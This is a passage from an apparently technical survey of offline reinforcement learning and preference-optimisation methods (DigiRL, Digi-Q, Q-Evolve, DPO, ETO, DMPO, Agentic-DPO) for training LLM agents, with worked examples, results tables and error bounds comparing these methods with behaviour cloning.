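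They also added attempts that a language model had made up without running the environment. ILQL's score fell in five of the seven settings in their results table, although they report four in the text. Their decoding formula may explain part of the weakness, since it uses $e^{\beta A}$ without the cloned model's probability. If their code also omits that probability, it lacks the component that made ILQL easier to tune in 2022.

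### Ranking candidates

Ranking suits critics that score whole commands. The agent samples $N$ commands from its own policy, and the critic picks the one with the highest score. How well this works depends on how likely the policy is to produce a good command. If the policy gives a good command a probability of 10%, that command appears among 4 candidates 34% of the time and among 16 candidates 81% of the time. At a probability of 0.1%, it appears among 16 candidates only 1.6% of the time.

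Ranking $N$ candidates can raise a command's probability by at most a factor of $N$, because a command must be among the candidates to be chosen. This limits both the gain and the damage. The weights in STEP-HRL change the odds of two commands in the same state by at most a factor of 2.9, so ranking 16 candidates can make much larger changes. However, it can also favour whichever candidate the critic overrates most.

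*QLASS* (2025) uses Q-values to guide a step-by-step search while the agent runs. The agent must generate extra candidates at every step of every task, which can be slow if it generates them one after another. Snell and colleagues built a version of ILQL that ranked whole utterances, but it scored lower than the token-level version and took about four times as long to generate text. CHAI, the negotiation method of Verma, Fu and colleagues, matched ILQL when well tuned but was more than twice as slow.

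Developers can avoid the running cost by ranking candidates during training and teaching the agent to write the winner directly.

### Keeping good steps: DigiRL's offline stage

DigiRL is the forerunner of this approach. It starts from AutoUI, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had cloned human demonstrations of phone use. The agent receives screenshots and outputs commands to tap a point on the screen, type text or press a button. A task might be to open a shop's website and select the first result for a product. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, classifies each attempt as a success or failure, and differs from human judges by 2.8% on average.

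In DigiRL's offline stage, Bai and colleagues ran AutoUI to collect about 1,500 attempts for each of two task sets, General and Web Shopping. They then cloned only the steps whose estimated advantage exceeded $1/H$, where $H$ is the step limit. This replaces the exponential weights of advantage-weighted regression (AWR) with a yes-or-no filter, so there is no temperature to tune. In DigiRL's full training, which adds live practice, the filter did about as well as AWR with the best of many temperatures.

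The advantage of the action at step $h$ combines the final result with a one-step estimate:

$$A_h = \lambda^{H-h} r_H + \big(1 - \lambda^{H-h} r_H\big)\big(V(s_{h+1}) + r_h - V(s_h)\big)$$

The final reward $r_H$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly credit for the result fades towards earlier steps. In a successful ten-step attempt with $\lambda = 0.5$, the result contributes 0.002 at the first step, so the filter keeps that step only if it raised the estimated chance of success by about 10 percentage points. At the ninth step the result contributes 0.5, and the filter keeps the step unless the estimated chance fell by more than 80 points. The filter could also keep useful steps from failed attempts, but in the offline stage the researchers trained only on successful ones.

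The offline stage raised AutoUI's success rate on unseen instructions from 14.6% to 62.8% on General tasks and from 17.7% to 45.8% on Web Shopping tasks. Cloning every step of the successful attempts, with no critic, reached 50.7% and 45.8%. On the instructions used in training, this method was about 5 points ahead on both sets of tasks. The critic's step filter therefore helped only on unseen General tasks, and most of the improvement came from dropping the failed attempts.

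DigiRL's critic estimates only state values, so it can assess the action the agent took but cannot compare it with others the agent might have taken, which would require Q-values.

### Imitating the best candidate: Digi-Q

Digi-Q trains a critic that can score any command in a given state, in three stages.

1. **Teach the model what actions do.** An ordinary vision-language model can describe a screenshot, but often can't tell whether tapping a certain point will open a new page. If the critic starts from such a model, it may ignore the action and give every command in a state the same value. Bai and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to answer whether an action will change the screen substantially. The labels come from comparing the pixels of consecutive screenshots, so nobody has to write them.
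2. **Freeze the model and train a small critic on top.** The critic reads the model's internal vector for its yes-or-no answer. Bootstrapping then updates only about 1% of the parameters, which avoids the instability of training the entire model.
3. **Train the agent to imitate the best candidate.** The cloned agent writes 16 commands for each logged state. The critic picks the one with the highest Q-value, and the agent trains on it if its advantage is high enough.

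The critic uses the same Q loss as IQL, but its state value is the ordinary average Q-value of the commands that the policy writes. This is safer than the asymmetric loss in GLIDER's published formula, because random errors cancel in an average.

The loss for the third stage is:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta(a_i)\, \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s)\Big]$$

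The value of $\delta(a_i)$ is 1 if command $a_i$ has the highest Q-value of the $N$ candidates and a positive advantage, and 0 otherwise. In the Web Shopping experiments, the advantage had to exceed 0.05, one divided by the 20-step limit. If no candidate qualifies, the agent learns nothing from that state, so it is not trained to copy a bad action just because it is the best available.

The table gives success rates on unseen instructions. Bai and colleagues reran the older methods, so their scores differ from those in *DigiRL*.

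| Method | General | Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| AutoUI, the cloned starting agent | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Cloning successful attempts | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL, offline stage | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q | 71.2% | 58.0% |

Digi-Q averages 64.6%, compared with 53.3% for DigiRL's offline stage, the best earlier offline method. This is a gain of 11.3 percentage points, or a relative gain of 21.2%. Cloning the successful attempts accounts for about 60% of Digi-Q's total gain over AutoUI, so the critic's contribution is large but smaller than that total.

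How the critic was built made a big difference. On Web Shopping, the method scored 31.9% without the first-stage fine-tuning, 37.5% when the critic learned to predict each attempt's final result instead of bootstrapping, and 47.6% when a different pair of pretrained models supplied the critic's inputs. Success also rose steadily as the number of candidates increased from 1 to 16.

### Comparisons with the same critic

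Bai and colleagues kept Digi-Q's critic fixed and changed only the policy loss. They tried AWR, imitating the best candidate, and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that multiplies the log-probability of each logged command by its advantage. The table shows success on Web Shopping and the KL divergence per token between the trained policy and the logged behaviour.

| Policy training | Success | KL divergence |
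|---|---|---|
| None (cloned agent) | 25.0% | 0 |
| AWR | 19.4% | 2.84 |
| REINFORCE | 37.5% | 7.15 |
| Imitating the best of 16 | 58.0% | 3.28 |

The researchers suggest that AWR did badly because it stays too close to the log. This doesn't fit the divergences well, since AWR moved almost as far as imitating the best candidate did. The training data is a more likely cause. About three quarters of the cloned agent's attempts would have failed, and the researchers mention that the critic's raw advantages were very small. Unless the temperature is also very small, the exponential weights are close to 1, and AWR clones the failures almost as strongly as the successes. Cloning only the successful attempts scored 43.8% on the same task set, more than twice AWR's result. The same reasoning would explain why nearly flat weights do little harm in STEP-HRL, whose log consists mostly of successful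 attempts.

The comparison only partly isolates the effect of the loss, because AWR and REINFORCE used one logged command per state while the winning method had 16 candidates to choose from. Each evaluation also had only 96 tasks, so AWR's 5.6-point shortfall against the cloned agent is about five tasks.

Snell and colleagues had run a similar test in the image dialogue with the yes/no penalty. Using ILQL's critic, the decoding-time shift scored −5.57, AWR −5.96 and GOLD, an off-policy gradient method for text, −7.58. AWR's best score was fairly close to that of the decoding-time shift, but its scores varied more across settings, with a standard deviation of 2.82 against 0.46, and each new setting required another training run. They thought that the exponential weights made the gradients too variable. Weights that are too sharp make training unstable, and weights that are too flat leave the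 agent close to cloning.

When a command has a negative advantage, the REINFORCE objective grows without limit as the command's probability approaches zero, so one mistaken advantage estimate can push the policy a long way. In Bai and colleagues' test, REINFORCE moved furthest from the logged data and varied most between runs.

### Lowering the probability of bad actions: Q-Evolve

A clipped update can still penalise a bad command, as REINFORCE does, but it limits the size of each change. Q-Evolve, introduced in *Self-evolving LLM agents with in-distribution Optimization* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, ICML 2026), uses a clipped update. The method begins with behaviour cloning and then repeats four steps.

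The cloned agent makes new attempts at its tasks, and the developer adds them to the expert demonstrations. Simple rules then penalise individual steps: −0.3 for a badly formatted output, −0.2 for an invalid command and −0.1 for a command that changes nothing. The rules use only the stored text, so the developer does not need to restore any earlier state of the environment.

The method trains the critic using IQL, with extra weight on successful attempts and on steps near the end of an attempt. The targets for these late steps depend most directly on an observed reward. Early targets consist almost entirely of other estimates, and without this weighting, errors in them would count as much as real evidence.

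**Calculate advantages over several steps.** With $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ as the one-step advantage, the method works backwards from the end of each attempt:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\gamma A_{t+1}$$

Suppose the agent puts the remote control on the sofa, picks it up again, walks to the armchair and puts it down there. The state value starts at 0.9, falls to 0.5, returns to 0.9 and then rises to 1. Without discounting, the one-step advantages are −0.4, +0.4, +0.1 and 0. The mistake's advantage is −0.4 when $\lambda$ is 0, about −0.18 when $\lambda$ is 0.5 and +0.04 when $\lambda$ is 0.9, because a higher $\lambda$ gives the mistake more credit for the recovery. A high $\lambda$ thus protects against errors in the critic but makes it harder to identify a bad step in a successful attempt.

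At this point the reward $r_t$ includes only the environment's reward. The rule-based penalties therefore affect the policy only through the state values, so the agent cannot earn credit just for tidy formatting.

**Update the policy.** The objective, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, is:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[g_t] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad g_t = \begin{cases} A_t \min(\eta_t,\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0 \\ A_t \max(\eta_t,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}) & \text{if } A_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

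The ratio $\eta_t$ is the new probability divided by the old one. (The formula on Zhang and colleagues' project page adds the KL term, but a penalty has to be subtracted from an objective that training maximises.) The objective stops improving once the ratio reaches $1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ for a good action or falls to $1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ for a bad one. Q-Evolve makes $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ larger than $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, so each update can cut a bad action's probability by a larger fraction than it raises a good one's.

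For example, with limits of 0.4 on decreases and 0.2 on increases, a bad action can fall to 60% of its old probability and a good one can rise to 120%. Zhang and colleagues describe the update as working on tokens. If the limits apply to each token separately, the probability of an eight-token command can fall to 1.7% ($0.6^8$) or rise to 430% ($1.2^8$) of its old value before the limits take effect.

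AWR cannot directly lower a logged command's probability, because its weights are always positive. The clipped update can, but some of the freed probability goes to commands that the critic has never assessed. This is why the garbage can's probability rises from 1% to 3% in the table at the start of this section. The KL penalty limits this shift.

After the update, the improved agent collects new attempts and the cycle repeats. Each update is offline because it uses a fixed dataset, but the method as a whole collects new data between updates.

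### Q-Evolve's results

The main comparison uses Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The cloning baseline is the same model after supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations. Among the other methods, ETO and *QLASS* also rely on extra attempts. ETO learns from pairs of better and worse attempts, and *QLASS* searches with Q-values at run time. Scores are out of 100.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | Average |
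|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Cloning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 | 62.1 |
| Best of N | 67.9 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 65.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 | 69.4 |
| *QLASS* | 70.3 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Q-Evolve | 70.5 | 76.3 | 69.7 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 79.4 |

Q-Evolve beats cloning by margins ranging from 7.4 points on WebShop to 30.7 on seen ALFWorld tasks. It beats *QLASS* by only 0.2 points on WebShop, so search and the clipped update were about equally useful there. But *QLASS* needed far more environment steps, which Zhang and colleagues put at 600,000, compared with about 20,000 for Q-Evolve to reach 90 on ALFWorld.

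The gains hold for other models. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, cloning scored 57.0 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks and 80.6 on unseen ALFWorld tasks, and Q-Evolve raised these to 82.4 and 90.3. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single round of Q-Evolve scored 87.3 on unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 62.3 for cloning. That test is the closest to the plain two-stage recipe, because the agent collected one batch of 13,000 steps and then trained offline.

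Q-Evolve's lead over cloning does not measure the value of the clipped update alone, because Q-Evolve also changes the labels, the critic and the advantages. A high score also does not require a clipped update. With nearly flat AWR weights, Zhen and colleagues scored higher on unseen ALFWorld tasks than Q-Evolve did with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although they scored lower on unseen ScienceWorld tasks. Their agent plans in subtasks and reads summaries, and Q-Evolve's does not. This difference in agent design may explain as much of the gap in scores as how each method uses its critic.

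## Can preference pairs replace a learned value function?

Every method in the previous section depends on a critic, which is hard to train and can be wrong. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains without a critic, using pairs of outputs in which one is preferred and the other rejected. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for single replies to a prompt, and other researchers then adapted it to agents that act over many steps.

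### How the loss works

DPO starts from nearly the same constrained problem as advantage-weighted regression (AWR), with rewards in place of advantages. A reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the cloned agent, takes the place of the behaviour policy. If $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty for moving away from the reference, the best policy has the same form as before:

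$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

DPO turns this formula around and reads the reward off the policy:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

The normalising term $Z(s)$ is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can compute it. However, it is the same for both outputs in a pair. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring $a^+$ to $a^-$ is $\sigma(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. In the difference, $Z(s)$ cancels. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

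$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right)\right]$$

In the earlier example, the cloned agent holding the second remote control assigns probabilities of 20% to the armchair, 79% to the sofa and 1% to the garbage can. In the preference pair, the armchair is preferred to the sofa. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the policy to 60% for the armchair and 39% for the sofa, the loss falls to 0.34 with $\beta$ at 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1 it falls only to 0.61, so a smaller $\beta$ pushes the policy further from the reference.

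The gradient shrinks as the policy learns to separate the pair. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the pair's weight in the example drops from 0.50 to 0.29. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

### What a loss without a critic gives up

DPO can serve as the second stage because it starts from a cloned model and trains on a fixed set of pairs. *Agent Q* (2024), which trains web agents, classes DPO as an offline reinforcement-learning method for this reason. *Agent Q* also stores the probability of each attempt when the agent produces it, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory.

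The logged rewards matter only for deciding which attempt in a pair is better. In NVIDIA's *Offline Training (SFT/DPO)*, a tutorial for agent developers, the developer collects two attempts per task and keeps the pair if their rewards differ by at least 0.1. The example code first discards unsuccessful attempts. In ALFWorld, every success earns exactly 1, so the remaining attempts would all have the same reward and form no pairs. A developer using ALFWorld therefore has to keep the failures.

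When a preference pair compares whole attempts, the log-probability of each attempt is a sum over its steps, so the loss pushes down every action in the rejected attempt with equal weight. Suppose a failed attempt delivers the first remote control correctly in four commands, then opens the same three drawers until the step limit. The loss penalises the four correct commands as heavily as the repeated drawer openings. The penalty cancels only where both attempts have the same history and action, such as when they begin with the same commands. A critic could give the four correct commands a higher value than the drawer openings.

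DPO on whole attempts also can't directly join good parts of different attempts. One failed attempt might find the first remote control and another the second. Both have a reward of 0, so they don't form a preference pair. A critic trained by bootstrapping could combine the two attempts' good parts if their states were similar enough.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, qualify this criticism. They prove that a policy trained by DPO can represent the correct advantage of every token when each token fully determines the next state. They also examined how a trained 2.8-billion-parameter model scored the words in a summary of a job offer. When they changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position, the model scored those words lower and left the other scores nearly unchanged. They call this a promising sign that DPO might join parts of different examples.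 The result is qualitative and limited to summaries, and the model had many comparisons from which to work out which words mattered, whereas an agent's log may contain only one pair per task.

### Contrasting failed and successful attempts: ETO

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which much of this work builds on. The cloned agent attempts each training task once. The developer pairs its attempt with the expert's and prefers the one with the higher reward, discarding the pair if the rewards are equal. DPO then trains the agent on the remaining pairs at a tenth of the cloning stage's learning rate. The cycle can be repeated with new attempts from the improved agent.

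On the five test sets in the Q-Evolve comparison, ETO beat cloning by 4.3 to 12.0 points. Adding the agent's own successes to the cloning data changed the cloned agent's scores by only −0.8 to +4.2 points, so at least part of ETO's gain came from also training on failures.

The gains did not last over repeated rounds. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance improved for two rounds and declined from the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second and third the agent performed worse than the cloned one. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, because each round uses the same tasks and expert attempts.

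They also tried pairs of single actions. The agent followed the expert's history up to some step and wrote its own next action, which was labelled according to the final reward. On WebShop, this lowered the cloned agent's score from 63.1 to 8.3. A learning rate ten times smaller and a $\beta$ five times larger brought it back to 62.8, still no better than cloning. The labels were unreliable because a sensible action counts as bad if the agent makes a mistake later.

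Cloning first was essential. Without it, ETO took the untrained model's WebShop score from 17.9 down to 12.5.

### Weighting the steps: DMPO

In Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, the objection to ETO is mathematical. The term $Z(s)$ depends on the state, and two attempts at a task pass through different states, so the terms no longer cancel. The proposed method, DMPO, limits how often the agent visits each combination of state and action, where DPO limits the action probabilities within each state. This gives one normalising constant for all states. The method also normalises each attempt's total reward for length, so that the constant cancels between attempts of unequal length. In the resulting loss, the logarithm for step $t$ of a $T$-step attempt (counting from zero) has the weight:

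$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and 30 steps, the first action has a weight of 1, the sixteenth 0.46 and the twenty-ninth 0.06. If the agent's only mistake is to put the second remote control on the sofa at step 29, the loss barely penalises it. The weights depend on a step's position, not its quality, so they don't replace a critic's value estimates.

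The mathematical objection also doesn't apply to every environment. In the derivation by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, the state-dependent terms cancel along each attempt as long as both attempts start from the same state and the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way. A text simulator can be this consistent, but a live website or a human customer usually isn't.

The measured differences between DMPO and ordinary DPO are small. When the training data included attempts with repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was worse on seen ALFWorld tasks with both models, by 0.041 with Llama-2. With those garbled attempts removed, DMPO scored 0.617 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, ETO 0.611 and cloning 0.560, so most of the gain over cloning came from learning from preference pairs rather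 than from the choice of method. DMPO's advantage was clearest with long failures. As the rejected attempts grew longer, the DPO agent's score fell quickly and the DMPO agent's did not.

### Finding the step that changed the outcome

Developers can also build pairs from single steps or groups of steps, and *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) combines both with pairs of whole attempts. For the single-step pairs, the cloned agent takes over partway through an expert attempt and continues to the end.

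In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start from the agent's failed attempts. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests five alternative actions and scores them along with the original. Where the original scores badly and an alternative scores well, the agent takes the alternative and continues by itself. Only alternatives that lead to success become preferred actions.

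On 103 research questions from the GAIA benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 35.9% with cloning, 38.9% with ETO and 49.5% with the new method. Without the check that the alternative led to success, the new method produced six times as many pairs (4,126 against 671) but scored only 43.6%. On the easiest questions, ETO again fell below the cloned agent by the third round. The check requires the developer to run the agent from the middle of old attempts, which a fixed log does not allow.

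### Comparing actions at the same state: Agentic-DPO

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) compares actions at single steps without running the environment. It assumes the expert's action is right and pairs it with a mistake the student is likely to make in the same state.

1. **Clone the expert.** The student trains on the demonstrations, and a frozen copy becomes the reference model.
2. **Sample the student's mistakes.** At each expert state, the current student writes four candidate actions, which nobody executes. The method drops candidates that it cannot parse and those that match the expert's action, such as a call to the same tool with the same arguments. It skips the step if none remain.
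3. **Pick the likeliest mistake.** The remaining candidate with the highest probability under the student becomes the rejected action, and the expert's becomes the preferred one.
4. **Train, then resample.** After a fixed number of updates, the improved student writes new candidates. The main experiments use five such rounds.

Sampling favours steps that the student has not yet mastered, because the method skips a step when all four candidates match the expert's action. This happens only 0.2% of the time if the student gives that action a probability of 20%, but 66% of the time if the probability is 90%.

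The preference loss is the DPO loss with a different coefficient for each pair:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(a^+, a^-) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a^+|, |a^-|)}}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an action. The logarithms are sums over tokens, so without this scaling a long reply to a customer could outweigh a short tool call simply because of its length. Training adds the ordinary cloning loss as an anchor:

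$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Chen and Yuille set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ to only 0.008. For an eight-token command, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is about 0.003, and a pair's weight would halve only when the difference between its two logarithms reached about 390. In practice the loss keeps pushing the two actions apart at a constant rate, so something else has to keep the policy from drifting.

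The method also presents the same decision in different formats, for example as a line of text or as structured data, with renamed tools, or after an invented mistake and its correction. Both actions in a pair get the same format, because otherwise the student might learn to prefer a writing style rather than a decision. This is a form of the rewording problem that also affects critics.

### What Agentic-DPO achieved

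The main test is $\tau$-bench retail, in which an agent uses a shop's tools to help a simulated customer over many turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| Cloning with varied formats | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| ETO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
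| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

At 9 billion parameters, Agentic-DPO nearly doubled the cloned agent's score and roughly matched an online method's 40.0%. ETO improved the two smaller models but scored 0.8 points below cloning on the largest. That gap is small compared with ETO's standard deviation of 11.8 points on that model, but with so much variation, a developer who trained once could have got a much worse agent. Chen and Yuille attribute the variation to comparing whole attempts. They do not say whether the training demonstrations came from the same retail tasks as the test, which would raise the scores of all the trained models.

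The other two benchmarks score individual decisions against recorded answers. In Mind2Web, where the agent chooses what to click or type on a web page, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% after cloning, 56.8% with ETO and 64.4% with Agentic-DPO. In StableToolBench, a test of tool calls, most of the 2-billion-parameter model's gain came from varied formats. The table shows the results after Chen and Yuille removed parts of the method.

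| StableToolBench accuracy (%) | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 57.1 | 65.4 |
| Cloning with varied formats | 83.4 | 72.4 |
| Agentic-DPO without the cloning stage | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Agentic-DPO without the anchor | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Agentic-DPO without varied formats | 88.0 | 74.4 |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 76.5 |

Without cloning first, the student wrote text that the parser could not read, and no run got any answers right. Without the anchor, the preference stage left the two models 10.9 and 9.9 points below cloning with varied formats, and the Gemma model fell below plain cloning too. Removing the varied formats lowered scores only slightly on the standard test, but on a version with altered tool descriptions and prompts, the smaller Qwen model fell 8.9 points, from 85.5% to 76.6%.

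The contribution of the comparison with the student's mistake is less clear. In Chen and Yuille's simplified analysis, the gradient from the preference loss starts out at least ten times smaller than the anchor's. In the armchair example, it would be about a hundred times smaller. The anchor also applies to the steps that survived sampling, so the student gets extra cloning practice on the decisions it tends to get wrong. That selection could explain part of the gain. The ablations do not include a run with the anchor alone on the same steps, which would settle the question.

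### How both actions can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two actions' log-probabilities, so it can fall while the preferred action becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). The table shows how it could happen in the armchair example, with $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.5.

| Policy | Armchair | Sofa | Garbage can | Preference loss | With anchor |
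|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.69 | 1.50 |
| Intended change | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Displacement | 10% | 5% | 85% | 0.30 | 1.46 |

The policy that throws the remote control away has the lowest preference loss because the sofa's probability has fallen by a larger factor than the armchair's. The anchor reverses the order of the policies because it increases the loss for every drop in the armchair's probability.

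Razin and colleagues produced the effect with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. They traced the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model. Word overlap between the responses did not predict it.

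In a more realistic test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer refusing unsafe requests, using pairs of replies it had written itself. In over 70% of the pairs, both replies were refusals. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because much of the probability that refusals lost went to replies that complied. Adding a cloning term prevented the drop, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar replies raised refusals more than the cloning term did.

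Displacement is hard to avoid in the two-stage recipe. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that if the reference model has cloned the preferred outputs perfectly, moving away from it must lower their average log-probability. ETO and Agentic-DPO come close to this case because both clone the expert and then prefer the expert's actions. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected replies on test data. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) warns of the same effect in agents trained on winning and losing attempts.

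Agentic-DPO uses the student's most likely mistake as the rejected action. That mistake will often resemble the expert's action, which may increase the risk of displacement, where the preference loss lowers the probability of the expert's action. Chen and Yuille added an anchor to prevent this. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 72.5% without the anchor, which is consistent with displacement, but some other instability could also have caused the drop.

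### Choices and states outside the demonstrations

Agentic-DPO replaces the critic with a rule that treats the expert's action as right and a different action as wrong. It therefore never uses the logged rewards and cannot learn to outperform the expert by finding a more valuable action. The rule also mislabels harmless alternatives. If the expert opens drawer 3 while searching for the remote control and the student would have opened drawer 8, the loss lowers the probability of drawer 8, even though nothing in the state made it a worse guess.

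Chen and Yuille also note that the method compares actions only in states from the expert's trajectories, so it cannot cover new situations that the student's own behaviour creates over a long task. The method's invented mistakes and corrections give some practice at recovery, but they are not based on what the student actually did. Chen and Yuille recommend the method when the demonstrations already cover the important decisions.

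*VH-GPO* (2026) takes its pairs from the student's failures. A teacher model takes over for part of the task, and then the student resumes. If the attempt succeeds, the loss favours the teacher's action over the student's at the first point where they differ. These pairs cover states that the student reaches, but collecting them requires running the environment to check whether the attempt succeeds.

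## When should the second stage beat cloning?

Cloning and offline reinforcement learning can train on the same log, but offline reinforcement learning is harder to get right, so a developer needs a reason to expect a gain from it. Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods in 2022 and derived an upper bound on the error of each, where the error is the expected return of the best possible policy minus that of the trained one.

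### Coverage and the two error bounds

The analysis treats the environment as a finite list of states. It also assumes that no attempt can earn more than 1 in total, which is true of ALFWorld. The quality of the log enters through the coverage coefficient:

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^*(s,a)$ is the share of the best policy's steps that take action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the same share in the log. In the ten-command remote-control game, each command makes up a tenth of the best policy's steps. If picking up the second remote control accounts for only 2% of logged steps, the ratio $d^*/\mu$ for that step is 5, so $C^*$ is at least 5. $C^*$ equals 1 only when the log matches the best policy's behaviour exactly, and is about 1.05 if 5% of the logged steps come from an unrelated policy and the rest from the best policy.

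The cloned policy in the analysis copies the logged action frequencies in every state the log contains, and acts at random everywhere else. Without constants and logarithmic factors, its error is at most:

$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}$$

$|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, $H$ the horizon and $N$ the number of logged steps. The two terms are the two parts of a cloned policy's shortfall described earlier. The first is the reward lost by copying an imperfect log. It doesn't contain $N$, so more data of the same kind can't reduce it. The second is the reward lost by reaching states missing from the log. The chance of reaching one is about $|\mathcal{S}|/N$ at each of the $H$ steps, and doing so loses at most the whole reward of 1.

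The offline reinforcement-learning method is the conservative one mentioned earlier, which penalises actions with few examples in the log. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and its error is at most:

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}$$

In this bound $C^*$ appears only next to $N$, so an imperfect log raises the amount of data needed but does not stop the error from approaching zero. The error falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, however, because estimating values from samples is noisy.

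The table applies both bounds to a task with 1,000 states and 30 steps.

| Log | $C^*$ | Cloning, 10,000 attempts | Offline RL, 10,000 attempts | Cloning, 1 million attempts | Offline RL, 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| About 2% of steps from elsewhere | 1.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| About 5% of steps from elsewhere | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
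| Two thirds of steps from elsewhere | 3 | above 1 | 0.85 | above 1 | 0.06 |

A bound above 1 guarantees nothing, because an agent cannot lose more than the whole reward. Cloning has the better guarantee when the log is perfect. With 10,000 attempts, the two guarantees are equal when about 2% of the steps come from elsewhere, and offline reinforcement learning has the better one above that. With 1 million attempts, they are equal at about 0.2%.

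These are worst cases, and in practice cloning does much better than its bound on a mixed log. About a quarter of the attempts that STEP-HRL's cloned agent added to its log failed. If all the expert attempts succeeded, about 83% of the attempts in the log were successful. A policy that reproduced the log perfectly would have a success rate about 0.17 below perfect on the training tasks, regardless of the bound's first term.

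### Why neither method wins on perfect demonstrations

Kumar and colleagues prove that when $C^*$ is 1, every offline method has an error of at least about $|\mathcal{S}|H/N$ in some environment. Cloning matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. With perfect demonstrations, the only mistakes left are in states that the log does not contain, so the log has no rewards for them either. A critic cannot estimate the value of actions in those states unless the researcher assumes some way of generalising from one state to another.

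The proof relies on a worst-case environment, but small experiments gave results consistent with it. On 10-by-10 grids where an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, cloning did best when the data came from the optimal policy. When the same policy generated the data from different starting squares, the offline methods did much better than cloning.

### Conditions that favour the second stage

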